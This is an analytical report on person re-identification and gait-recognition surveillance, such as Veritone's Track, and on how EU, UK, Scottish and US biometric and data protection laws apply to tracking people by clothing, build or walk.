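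Veritone also sells Track in the same suite as a product called IDentify, and promotes comparing booking photographs with video. An investigator with both kinds of tool could follow an unknown person by their clothing, then use their face to search for a name.

### Whether Track gets round limits on face recognition

Critics argue that Track lets police avoid laws that restrict face recognition. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that Track was meant to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He added that it also helps when a face is hidden.

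Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called Track the first product he had seen that makes it feasible to track particular people at scale. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, gave the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. Following that person through many saved videos would be "pretty equivalent to face recognition", he said. Gacek replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool.

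Both descriptions can be accurate, because a search that shortens the review of footage also produces a record of someone's movements. Wessler's example is also technically sound, since clothing is normally a same-day cue, but a coat worn all winter can be used to match someone for months.

Whether police are using Track to avoid a ban is less certain. Veritone had public-sector clients in California, Washington, Colorado, New Jersey and Illinois, but MIT Technology Review could not establish whether agencies in places with bans had adopted the product. The Marshall Project describes how officers in San Francisco and Austin tried to get around such limits by asking other agencies to run face searches for them.

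### From authorisation to use

The table lists the main steps in Track's spread through the public sector.

| Date | Event | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The office that supports US attorneys authorises Track | Permission to use it |
| October 2024 | Veritone describes Track as "in trials" with police and with law firms representing them | Testing |
| February 2025 | Track becomes available through a Defense Department marketplace | Permission to buy it |
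| May 2025 | MIT Technology Review reports 400 customers, including police and universities | Adoption, but not how often customers run searches |
| September 2026 | Veritone becomes an approved supplier to British police | Permission to buy from the company |

The software went from trials to 400 customers in seven months. Cloud software can spread that quickly, but some of these customers may have done little more than try it.

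The evidence of federal use is mixed. MIT Technology Review reports that US attorneys began using Track for criminal investigations in August 2024. That month, Veritone (2024) said only that the attorneys' offices had authorised Track and "will be able to" use it. The company also mentioned a $15 million purchase agreement with the Justice Department, but the agreement covers Veritone's products generally, so it does not show how much the department spent on Track.

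The US Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ Veritone aiWARE* (2025) covers four Veritone products, but not Track. This doesn't rule out the department's use of Track, because each part of the department must complete separate privacy documents for its own installation. The assessment says that Veritone's wider platform analyses "multimedia and biometric information". The department approved the assessment in March 2025, more than three years after the platform received an authorisation in October 2021.

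Veritone says the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department also use its software. That software includes face recognition and other tools, so the departments' contracts are not evidence that they use Track. Neither department answered MIT Technology Review's questions.

### Track in 2026

In May 2025, Steelberg expected Track to work on live video within a year. In July 2026, Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026) still described it as a tool for recorded video and did not mention a live version, though Veritone may have one. Intel also says that Track supports human decisions and "does not perform automated identification or enforcement".

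The public sector was Veritone's fastest-growing market in 2025 but made up only 6% of its business. *Veritone Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Griffin, 2026) reports that public-sector revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was lower than a year earlier. The company, which was also cutting jobs, blamed a delay in extending a Defense Department contract after money moved to the conflict in Iran. These figures cover all of Veritone's public-sector products, so they don't show whether sales of Track rose or fell.

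Some of the company's new business has no clear connection to Track. Its contract with the California Highway Patrol is for Redact, which removes sensitive information from recordings before their release. In Britain, Veritone (2026) announced that it had won a place on a purchasing framework for digital forensic software, worth up to £960 million over eight years across all 12 suppliers. The announcement doesn't mention Track, and Veritone warns investors that British forces may not buy its products.

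Evidence that the technology produces results is weaker still. Steelberg told MIT Technology Review that several ongoing court cases included video evidence from Track, but would not name them. Queen Mary University of London credits Vision Semantics' technology with helping to solve a $32 million theft in the United States and a murder in Australia. It doesn't name either case, so readers can't check whether the search found the suspect or only saved time after police had already done so.

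### Ordinary camera software

Organisations can search video by appearance without a specialist police product. The camera maker Avigilon, which Motorola Solutions bought in 2018, sells a function called Appearance Search. An operator selects a person in one recording, and the software looks for similar figures in footage from the site's other cameras.

Intel (2026) promoted a person-tracking product called airaTrack in a March 2026 article about the growth of surveillance in stadiums, company campuses and public infrastructure. The article is marketing and does not document use at any particular stadium. Still, this kind of search probably suits a stadium better than a whole city, because the operator controls all the cameras, most visitors keep the same clothes on, and everyone leaves after a few hours.

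### Street cameras and drones

Police increasingly connect cameras they previously had to search one by one. Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026) describes Axon Fusus, a system that brings street cameras, body cameras and drones into one display. Axon's example of success was a hit-and-run that officers resolved in 20 minutes. It involved Lightpost, a number-plate camera, so it shows the value of finding a vehicle quickly, not of recognising someone's body or clothing.

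Suppliers also advertise searches that they have not yet built. In May 2026, the video analysis company VIDIZMO emailed a deputy police chief in Johnson City, Tennessee, about combining footage from Axon body cameras with data from Flock, which is best known for its number-plate cameras. VIDIZMO said investigators could then search "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds", at prices starting from $127 per user per month. Its chief executive later told the news site 404 Media that the company had not run face recognition on Flock footage or built the necessary export tool. Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026) describes the offer and the admission.

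Another Flock product, which could be mistaken for gait recognition, searches the movements of vehicles. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it can search without a number plate, a name or even a crime. Flock was still testing the tool in August 2026, according to *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* (Bonk, 2026). It raises a similar problem for anonymity, because a driver's routine can be as distinctive as clothing, but its accuracy depends on different evidence.

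### Chinese police systems

Chinese companies were selling re-ID and gait recognition before Veritone launched its product. In March 2019, CloudWalk announced a system that follows people by clothing, hairstyle and posture when face recognition is not enough. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk re-identification technology extends facial biometric tracking with improved accuracy* reports a mean average precision of 91.14% on Market-1501, a dataset in which people do not change clothes. CloudWalk also said its modules for detecting and tracking pedestrians were widely used in security and transport, but the benchmark score does not show how well they worked there.

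CloudWalk has also contributed to surveillance systems in Xinjiang, where China has been accused of detaining up to a million people in camps. Biometric Update does not report that the new re-ID system was in use there.

The evidence of police use is stronger for Watrix, the gait recognition company. The Associated Press reported in November 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using its software. Watrix's chief executive claimed that it could recognise people from up to 50 metres away, even from behind, with 94% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were in the comparison database or how often the software raised false alarms, and it does not show how many arrests the software contributed to.

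By 2026, Chinese suppliers were also offering police forces cameras that measure the body in other ways. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that at a Beijing exhibition in June, the camera company Tiandy demonstrated a device that estimates heart rate and blood pressure from about ten seconds of video. Tiandy recommended it for interrogation waiting areas, where police usually already know who the people are.

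### Shops and other businesses

Shops may want to know how customers move between departments, whether they return and which displays they stop at. CloudWalk advertised its 2019 system for this purpose as well as for policing, and said that information on customers' behaviour would help merchants make better decisions. CloudWalk did not name any shop or provide measurements of the benefit in its announcement.

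Amazon's checkout-free shops are a clearer example of a system in daily use. The first opened to the public in Seattle in January 2018. Cameras follow shoppers as they take products from the shelves, so the system can charge each person's account when they leave. Customers can easily check the result by looking at their bill. But the system mainly has to keep track of people during one visit, which is easier than recognising them on another day.

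Veritone also suggested its original Tracker for use by stadiums, private security firms, nurseries, care homes and property managers. A care home could use it to find a resident who had wandered off, and a property manager could use the same function to learn when a tenant came home and with whom.

### Gait as evidence in court

Gait evidence in court is usually the opinion of a human expert. In Britain, a podiatrist gave such evidence at the Old Bailey in 2000, in a trial over jewellery robberies. In *R v Otway* (2011), the Court of Appeal upheld the use of a podiatrist's gait comparison in a murder case.

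In a typical comparison, the expert watches footage of the offender and a separate recording of the suspect, then lists similarities and differences, such as feet that turn outwards or an arm that hardly swings. Rank-1 scores for gait networks measure gallery searches rather than this kind of comparison, so a court can learn little from them about how reliable the expert's opinion is.

In 2017, the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh published *Forensic gait analysis: a primer for courts*. The primer describes the scientific support for forensic gait analysis as extremely limited. There were no verified error rates for the methods in use and no reliable database of how common different gait features are.

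The missing database matters because a similarity is only as informative as the feature is rare. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

probability of the similarity if the suspect is the offender / probability of the similarity if someone else is

Suppose the offender and the suspect both walk with the left foot turned outwards. If the suspect always walks this way and 5% of other people do, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. If the offender could be any of 1,000 equally likely people, the match raises the probability that the suspect is the offender from 0.1% to about 2%. If other evidence has narrowed the possibilities to ten equally likely people, the same match raises the probability from 10% to 69%.

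An expert who does not know whether the feature occurs in 5% or 25% of people cannot calculate the ratio. The expert also cannot simply multiply the frequencies of several features, because they may share a cause. For example, one stiff hip may cause a short step, a lean and an uneven arm swing.

### The arrest in Nagpur

Police in Nagpur, India, credited gait analysis with an arrest in October 2026. On the evening of 16 October, a man entered the home of an 82-year-old woman and attacked her with a wooden club. Officers examined footage from more than 80 cameras and arrested a 35-year-old suspect, The Hitavada reported on 20 October (*Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker*, 2026).

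Police say gait analysis "aided by AI tools and technical data" led them to the man. They also say he often changed his clothes to avoid recognition, which would make his walk a more useful clue than what he wore.

The report doesn't name the software or explain what it did. The software may have compared walks automatically and ranked possible suspects, or it may only have found pedestrians and sharpened the pictures while officers looked for a familiar walk. "Technical data" might mean phone records, which could have been enough to identify the man without a gait match.

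Police linked the suspect to five other cases during his interrogation, but this doesn't independently confirm the gait evidence, because it came after the arrest and the newspaper reports no conviction. The case shows that police are willing to credit gait and AI tools with an arrest, but not how often the same method would lead them to the wrong person.

### Evidence for the benefits

Faster video review is the most believable benefit. If 80 cameras each recorded two relevant hours, an officer would have 160 hours of video to watch, or 40 hours at four times normal speed. Software that returned 300 ten-second clips would leave 50 minutes to watch. Gacek told StateScoop about a university police chief who had 3,000 cameras and no practical way to monitor them all.

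Neither Veritone's announcements nor the news reports on Track include a controlled measurement of the time saved. A proper test would give the same footage to investigators with and without the software, then compare their speed and how many appearances of the suspect they missed. Speed alone could mislead, because an investigator who trusts the software's list of clips may finish early when the list is incomplete.

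**Missing people.** Veritone recommends Track for the first 48 hours after someone disappears. This is a sensible use of re-ID, since relatives may know what the person was wearing and a false match usually takes only a few minutes to check. But Veritone's product page doesn't state how many people Track has found or compare it with ordinary searches. Veritone's claims about rescuing trafficking victims lack the same evidence, and those victims may have changed clothes many times.

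**Masked suspects.** Long-range tests of FarSight on people without a usable face are evidence that the underlying method can produce leads. But FarSight is a different system from Track, and its results do not measure how many masked suspects police have caught.

### Evidence for the harms

Veritone's Track can be used to follow protesters. Veritone demonstrated it to MIT Technology Review on footage from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Gacek described customers who wanted to find riot suspects. The same search would work on footage of a peaceful demonstration. Stanley considered abuse particularly likely in federal agencies, at a time when the government was increasing its monitoring of protesters, immigrants and students. That is a reason for concern about future use, but MIT Technology Review does not describe any agency using Track against peaceful protesters.

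Police search camera networks for people whose behaviour is hardly criminal. Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, reports on 1,200 logs in which officers gave loitering as a reason to retrieve footage of people in cars and on foot. The logs are direct evidence of how police use camera footage, but they do not show that software matched anyone by clothing or build.

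False matches could lead police to suspect the wrong person. Researchers have measured false matches in the laboratory, including those between people wearing the same colour, but nobody seems to have measured how many such errors human reviewers miss in police investigations.

Known wrongful arrests involve face recognition, but they give some idea of what can go wrong with body matching. Fortune (2025) describes a case in which police relied on a face recognition match even though DNA and fingerprints pointed to another suspect. Many departments forbid arrests based only on such a match, yet officers make them anyway. Officers could make the same mistake with a body match, perhaps more easily if they treat ten clips in a timeline as independent evidence when the system matched them all by the same coat.

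The reports on Track and on the Nagpur arrest do not link any wrongful arrest to non-face matching, but this is weak reassurance because Veritone has not named the court cases that involve Track, and Fortune reports that few police departments keep records of their use even of face recognition. A defendant may therefore never learn that a clothing search produced the first lead. Even when someone does raise the software's role, the police may dispute it. Biometric Update mentions a woman in Detroit who blames a face match for her arrest, while the police deny having used face recognition in her case.

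Wessler argues that Track lets officers search video they would previously have ignored, as well as speeding up existing police work. When following one person through a city's cameras takes a team several days, police will usually do it only for serious crimes, but if it takes an hour, they can also do it for minor offences or out of curiosity.

The loss of practical anonymity follows fairly directly from what the software does. People might also avoid a protest, a clinic or a place of worship if they expected someone to reconstruct their route afterwards. The ACLU gives good reasons to expect this in its criticism of Track, but does not measure how many people would stay away.

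## European and British law

European data protection law gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. The lawful uses of a re-ID system in the EU and the United Kingdom therefore depend heavily on whether its embeddings count as biometric data. Embeddings of gait probably do, those of build may, and those of clothing probably don't. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than data protection law does.

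### Three conditions for biometric data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to businesses and most public bodies in the EU. The Law Enforcement Directive applies to police and other authorities when they prevent or investigate crime. Both define biometric data as personal data that meet three conditions:

- They result from specific technical processing.
- They relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
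- They allow or confirm the unique identification of that person.

Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable person. Nguyen and colleagues, whose study of object-search models includes a legal analysis, explain that the EU's Court of Justice treats video images as personal data if someone can link them to a particular person. In 2007, European regulators reasoned that a whole video surveillance system handles personal data, even if most people in the pictures remain unknown, because its purpose is to identify them. They rejected the argument, which a station operator might make, that only images of the few passengers the police are looking for count as personal data.

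The table applies the definition to three kinds of embedding.

| | Gait | Body shape | Clothing, kept for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an ordinary camera system |
| Specific technical processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bodily or behavioural characteristic | Yes | Yes | No, if it records only clothes |
| Unique identification | Disputed, but likely | Disputed | Possible for a few hours |
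| Biometric data | Probably | Uncertain | Probably not |

Gait, clothing and body embeddings all meet the processing condition. A recording of a passer-by is not biometric data in itself, but a re-identification network turns it into a template for comparison, as a face recognition system does.

A coat does not meet the second condition of the definition because it is a possession, whereas gait is a behavioural characteristic and build is a physical one. Someone could argue that taste in clothes is a behavioural characteristic, but that would stretch the definition a long way. The one-day limit on keeping the data makes no difference, because the definition does not mention how long an operator keeps it.

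### Whether re-ID embeddings identify anyone uniquely

Lawyers disagree most about the third condition. Nguyen and colleagues think re-ID systems are unlikely to meet it because they rely on "soft" biometrics, such as hair colour, skin tone and body shape, which are not unique and may not last. Surveillance pictures are also often too coarse to show anything more distinctive. They add that if a combination of such cues were enough, any AI search for a person's appearance would count as biometric identification.

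The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a broader view of identification in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. It considered an operator who stores biometric templates to detect when someone re-enters an area or enters another one. The Board concluded that the purpose is unique identification from the start, even if the operator only wants to keep showing that person the same advertisements. This practice is very close to re-ID, and it counts as identification even if the operator doesn't know the person's name.

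The Board's example assumes that the templates are already biometric, so it doesn't extend the definition of biometric data to clothing. But it is a strong argument for including gait and body shape when an operator uses them to pick out one person.

If "unique" means that an embedding must single out one person reliably, as in the narrower reading, the same embedding could be biometric in a small station and not in a large city. Suppose a body-shape system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000. A search among 160 people would produce 0.16 false matches on average, and a search among a million would produce about 1,000. A supplier could also avoid the stricter rules by selling a less accurate product.

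Nguyen and colleagues argue more convincingly that nobody can easily tell which cues a network used for a particular match. This makes it harder to classify an embedding as clothing data. *AttriBE* found information about sex and body mass index in re-ID embeddings, so an operator cannot assume that a network trained on images of whole people records only their clothes. Text labels such as "red coat, grey backpack" would be easier to defend as clothing data. The status of an embedding made only from cropped images of clothing would be less certain, because the cut of a coat still shows something of the wearer's body.

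### What classification changes

The GDPR bans the use of biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A station can hardly get explicit consent from everyone who walks past a camera. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police may use biometric data this way only when strictly necessary, with suitable safeguards and, in most cases, a law that authorises it.

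A shop that keeps only clothing data for a day avoids the restrictions on biometric data, but it still needs a lawful reason to collect the data. It has to tell customers what it is doing, limit the data to that purpose, store the data securely and delete them on time. People can ask for a copy of their data or object to their use. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area also requires a data protection impact assessment, whether or not the data are biometric.

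Deleting the embeddings after a day achieves little if the operator keeps the video for a month, because the network can produce them again from the footage. The operator would need to limit how long it keeps both, or at least prevent anyone from reprocessing the old footage.

An operator might refuse a person's request for a copy of their footage because it doesn't know which figure in the archive is them. The GDPR allows this unless the person supplies enough information to be found. A photograph of them wearing the same coat might be enough, since the system is designed to find people from photographs.

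Clothing data can also reveal sensitive facts by showing where someone goes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of cameras repeatedly detecting a person entering religious or political buildings. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information can belong to a special category. A timeline of someone's movements, built by tracking their red coat, could therefore need the stricter protection given to special category data if it reveals their religion.

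### The AI Act's wider definition

Like the GDPR, the EU's AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing and relates to a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics, but it does not require that the data allow or confirm unique identification. A gait or body-shape embedding can therefore be biometric data under the Act even if it does not allow unique identification. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble lists body shape, gait and posture among the features that biometric identification may use. Clothing is not on that list, and the Act's definition still requires a bodily or behavioural characteristic.

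The strictest rules apply to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms, but they do not bind courts.

According to the guidelines, a notice about cameras does not by itself make people actively involved. Surveillance cameras on a metro station ceiling are remote, but a gate that passengers deliberately approach to use a biometric ticket is not. The definition also excludes verification, so it would not cover a gate that checks an employee's walk against her own stored recording.

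### Whether unnamed people form a reference database

A re-ID search compares one unknown figure with a gallery of other unknown figures. On a narrow reading of the AI Act, this is not identification, because the Act refers to "establishing the identity" of a person. Matching a woman's walk at a shop and a station would show only that the same unknown person visited both. The Commission's example of a reference database, a police collection of suspects' facial images or templates, fits this reading.

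Other parts of the guidelines favour a broader reading. Their example of a gait system that checks CCTV footage against "previously captured templates" is classed as remote biometric identification, though it does not mention names. The Commission also writes that using a system to follow people, for instance to see which way a suspect escapes, can count as identification. It infers this from the Act's exception for the "localisation or identification" of suspects, since police can locate someone by following them.

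That inference is not conclusive. Police can also locate a suspect by matching a face on one camera to a named photograph, so the exception would make sense even if following an unnamed person were not identification. The broader reading is still more convincing for most police work, because investigators often know who the suspect is before they search, and a stored template of the suspect's gait could serve as a reference database with one entry. The law is less clear when the gallery contains only unnamed strangers. Until a court rules on this, an operator should not assume that the lack of names puts a system outside the Act.

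Neither reading covers a system that follows someone only by a coat, since the template contains no biometric data.

### Real-time police use

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also use it to look for a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and the list does not include ordinary shoplifting.

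These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing the use, and each state may allow all three, some or none. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

Whether a search counts as real-time depends on how soon it follows the recording. The Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. If police search a station's cameras by gait ten minutes after a robbery, while the suspect is probably still on the platform, that could well be real-time use, but the same search the next morning would not be.

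The ban covers only law enforcement use, including use by private companies acting for the police. It does not cover a shopping centre that tracks customers for marketing, but the GDPR still applies, and the system may be high-risk under the AI Act.

### High-risk duties and their postponement

The AI Act classes most other remote biometric identification systems as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and test accuracy. Users must provide competent human oversight. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate.

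Police who search recordings for a particular suspect will also need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. Approval is not required for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. This exception could cover many re-ID searches, because investigators often begin with an unknown figure near a crime scene.

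These duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirement for approval of later searches is part of the same set of rules, so it is presumably delayed too. The ban on real-time use and the data protection laws remain in force.

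Police clothing searches could still be high-risk because the Act's high-risk list includes profiling by police during investigations. The legal definition of profiling covers the automated analysis of a person's "location or movements", which arguably includes a timeline of the woman in the red coat. Nguyen and colleagues regard such searches as preparation for profiling and think they fall outside the directive's restrictions on fully automated decisions, because officers combine the results with other evidence. That argument does not exempt the searches from the high-risk category, which does not require a fully automated decision.

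### Augmented cameras and BriefCam in France

France has dealt more directly than most countries with software that analyses people without recognising their faces. In 2022 its data protection regulator, the CNIL, published a position that distinguished "augmented" cameras from biometric recognition. It concluded that police still could not use these cameras to detect offences without a specific law, so a system can be unlawful even if it is not classed as biometric.

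In 2023, France passed a law for the Paris Olympics that allowed an experiment in which software alerted operators to predetermined events, such as abandoned luggage, a fall or a dangerously dense crowd. The law ruled out face recognition, biometric identification and any processing of biometric data. Software can detect a fall without recognising the same person on another camera, so the experiment gave police no general permission for re-identification.

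The experiment was due to end in March 2025. The Constitutional Council struck down Parliament's first attempt to extend it because the extension had too little connection to the transport security law that contained it. The government then proposed extending the experiment to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

BriefCam, software from a company owned by Canon, is closer to re-ID because it searches recorded video for people by features such as clothing. It also offers face recognition. In November 2023 the investigative news outlet Disclose reported that the French national police had been using it since 2015 without telling the CNIL.

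French authorities have since reached different conclusions about different uses:

- In December 2023 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, overturned an emergency order against a group of municipalities around Deauville that used BriefCam. The emergency procedure required a serious and obviously unlawful breach of a fundamental freedom, which is a much stricter test than ordinary illegality.
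- In December 2024 the CNIL accepted that national police could use such software on recordings in criminal investigations, under the existing rules for software that links evidence. It ordered the Interior Ministry to correct its failure to follow those rules and to deal with the face recognition function.
- In January 2025 the administrative court in Grenoble ruled that the town of Moirans was using BriefCam unlawfully and ordered it to stop.

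The three decisions are easier to reconcile than they appear. The Deauville order came from an urgent procedure, while the Moirans ruling followed a full examination of the case. The CNIL's finding on the police concerned investigators with specific legal powers that a town hall does not automatically have. None of the three gives French authorities a general right to track people by their clothing.

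### Data protection and police searches in the UK

The UK kept the European definition of biometric data after leaving the EU. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) quotes it from the Data Protection Act 2018 and gives gait as an example of a characteristic that can identify a person. British police therefore face much the same question about unique identification as police in the EU, but the AI Act does not apply to their work in the UK.

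The consultation, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, sorted the technologies into three groups. Biometric technologies match faces, fingerprints or other characteristics. Inferential technologies look for behaviour, such as someone repeatedly pacing near a known suicide spot. Object recognition finds things such as hats, bags and cars. The Home Office gives the example of searching hundreds of hours of CCTV to trace the route of a violent suspect wearing a particular jacket.

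That example is re-ID, though it isn't called that. It fits the object category if the software looks only for a jacket, but many re-ID networks compare the whole person, including hair and build. The same request could therefore be object recognition with one product and biometric matching with another, and the officer making it would probably not know which.

The consultation asked whether the new law should cover technology that identifies clothing and belongings. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, replied that the law should depend on what a tool does and cover any policing tool that identifies, matches, monitors or profiles people. This approach seems better for re-ID because nobody would have to work out which cues a network used. Such a law would also cover simple searches for a lost child's coat, so Parliament would need to set lighter rules for less intrusive uses.

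The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, wants any new law to build on existing law. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supports responsible police use of biometrics but insists that data protection law stay central. Data protection law already applies to clothing searches, even if the new framework does not.

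The consultation dealt only with overt surveillance. Secretly following a particular suspect through a camera network may need separate authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, whichever cue the software uses.

### The government's decision of November 2026

The British government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would legislate. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law will cover the use of biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies" by police and other public bodies. The law will give these bodies specific powers and duties, and a new independent body will monitor compliance. The phrase "similar technologies" could include searching footage for a person by their jacket, but it does not clearly do so.

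In extreme cases, the new body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a police force from using a technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, but such tests barely exist for body and gait recognition. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime.

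EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the consultation received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative of public opinion. The framework would apply in England and Wales through the Police Reform Bill.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner William Webster welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether each technology works and is acceptable, how the government would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. Webster considers it essential that Parliament can add technologies later. Parliament could then add clothing searches if the first version of the law omits them, but police could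 use them under the existing rules in the meantime.

### Scotland

Scotland has its own biometrics commissioner and a definition of biometric data that suits re-ID better. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 covers information about bodily or behavioural characteristics that can establish identity, alone or combined with other information, and expressly includes photographs and other recordings of a person's body. Build and hair colour therefore do not each have to be unique, which avoids much of the dispute over soft biometrics. But the commissioner oversees policing bodies, not every organisation that runs cameras in public places.

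Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, has called for a new strategy for public CCTV cameras. In *From ambivalence to assurance*, Plastow argues that government policy has not moved on since the national CCTV strategy of 2011, which the commissioner's office calls "hopelessly outdated". In September 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* (Liang, 2026) reported that AI video analysis and live facial recognition had outgrown the old framework. A new strategy could cover clothing searches by councils as well as face recognition by police, but it would not by itself create legal powers or penalties.

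In the *Letter to Neil Gray MSP, Cabinet Secretary for Justice*, Plastow also supports requiring an act of the Scottish Parliament before police use live facial recognition. According to Computer Weekly, Gray replied that any police use would be lawful and proportionate, and that the Scottish government would watch how Westminster developed its framework. A Scottish law limited to live facial recognition would leave searches of recorded video by gait or clothing under the existing rules.

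One proposal would extend the Scottish commissioner's authority to public-space cameras. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics watchdog backs expanded oversight role for Scotland* reports that the UK commissioner supports a stronger Scottish role but warns that limited powers and resources may restrict oversight. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner*, reports that Scottish ministers have committed to considering an extension to prisons. The camera extension would matter more for re-ID, because councils run many of the cameras that could be used to follow a person across a town.

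## Law in the United States, China and other countries

American rules on biometric data come mostly from states and cities, and they differ in which bodily features they cover and whether they bind companies or the police. For example, police might search a week of recorded city video for a man by his green jacket and then, in case he has changed clothes, by his limping gait. In most of the country no biometric statute restricts either search, so the main limit, if there is one, is the US Constitution.

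### State laws and the cues they cover

| Law | Cues covered | Who is bound | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | Eyes, fingerprints, voice, hand and face | Private organisations | The person affected |
| Texas, section 503.001 | The same five | Anyone who captures them for a commercial purpose | State attorney general |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Bodily and behavioural characteristics, including gait | Larger businesses and data sellers | State authorities; individuals only after some data breaches |
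| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Bodily and behavioural characteristics, including gait | Businesses of any size | Attorney general and the person affected |
| Washington, older biometric law | Unique biological patterns, but no data generated from video | Businesses with a commercial purpose | Attorney general |
| Massachusetts, section 220 | Searches for a face among pictures of identified people | Police | The section gives individuals no right to sue |

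The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines biometrics by a closed list that includes neither gait nor build. It also expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. Under this wording, Veritone could defend its claim that Track uses no biometrics, provided the software ignores faces.

That condition matters because networks trained on whole bodies often learn to use the face too. Someone filmed from the front might argue that a body embedding contains a scan of their face geometry. In Illinois, they could use that argument to sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

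Texas has almost the same list, but individuals can't sue. The Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act* gives the maximum penalty as $25,000 per violation. FindLaw's *Capture of Biometric Data* reproduces a newer Texas section, which restricts government use of AI to identify people from biometric data. It applies only where gathering the data would infringe an existing right under a constitution or another law. Its definition of biometric data also excludes data generated from video, so the section doesn't cover a police search of camera footage.

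California's definition is much wider. According to the text reproduced by Prighter, it covers characteristics used "singly or in combination with each other" to establish identity, and it lists "gait patterns or rhythms". A person's build doesn't have to be unique to be covered, which avoids much of the European dispute over soft biometrics. But the law mainly gives people rights to learn what data a business holds about them, have it deleted and limit some uses. It does not generally require businesses to get consent before recording people on camera.

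Clothing is not a bodily characteristic, so it is not biometric information in California. A shop might also argue that clothing worn in the street is publicly available information, which the state's privacy law exempts. The exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. *SB435*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2025–26 session, would remove the part of the exemption that covers information a consumer disclosed to someone who then made it available.

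Two Washington State laws lead to opposite results for the same camera. The older one, *RCW 19.375.010*, excludes video recordings and any "data generated therefrom", so it does not cover any kind of re-ID from ordinary cameras. The 2023 health data law treats biometric data as health data, and Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act* shows that this includes gait patterns that contain identifying information. Under this law, a shop that recognised returning customers by their walk would normally need their consent.

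Customers could also sue, because the state's consumer protection act allows them to enforce the health data law, as Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)* explains. Their case would depend largely on whether gait data "identifies a consumer" when the shop doesn't know the customer's name. Perkins Coie's *Washington State Joins Biometric Litigation Fray* describes the definition as complex and ambiguous and predicts litigation over it.

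Nevada's health data law also mentions gait, according to BCLP's *Washington My Health Data Act FAQs Processing Biometric Data*. Thirteen states had general privacy laws by November 2023, and the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Biometrics Report* (2024) found that each state defined biometric data slightly differently. A company with shops in several states may therefore need consent for a gait search in one state but not in another.

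### Police rules in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 220*, a police law, defines "facial recognition" to include identifying somebody by the physical characteristics of their "face, head or body". It defines "other remote biometric recognition" to include gait.

The operative rule is far narrower. It requires police to send a written request to one of three agencies, and usually to have a court order, before a "facial recognition search". Such a search compares an image containing an unknown person's face with still images of identified people. A gait search of city cameras meets no part of this definition, because it doesn't need a face and it searches video of unidentified people.

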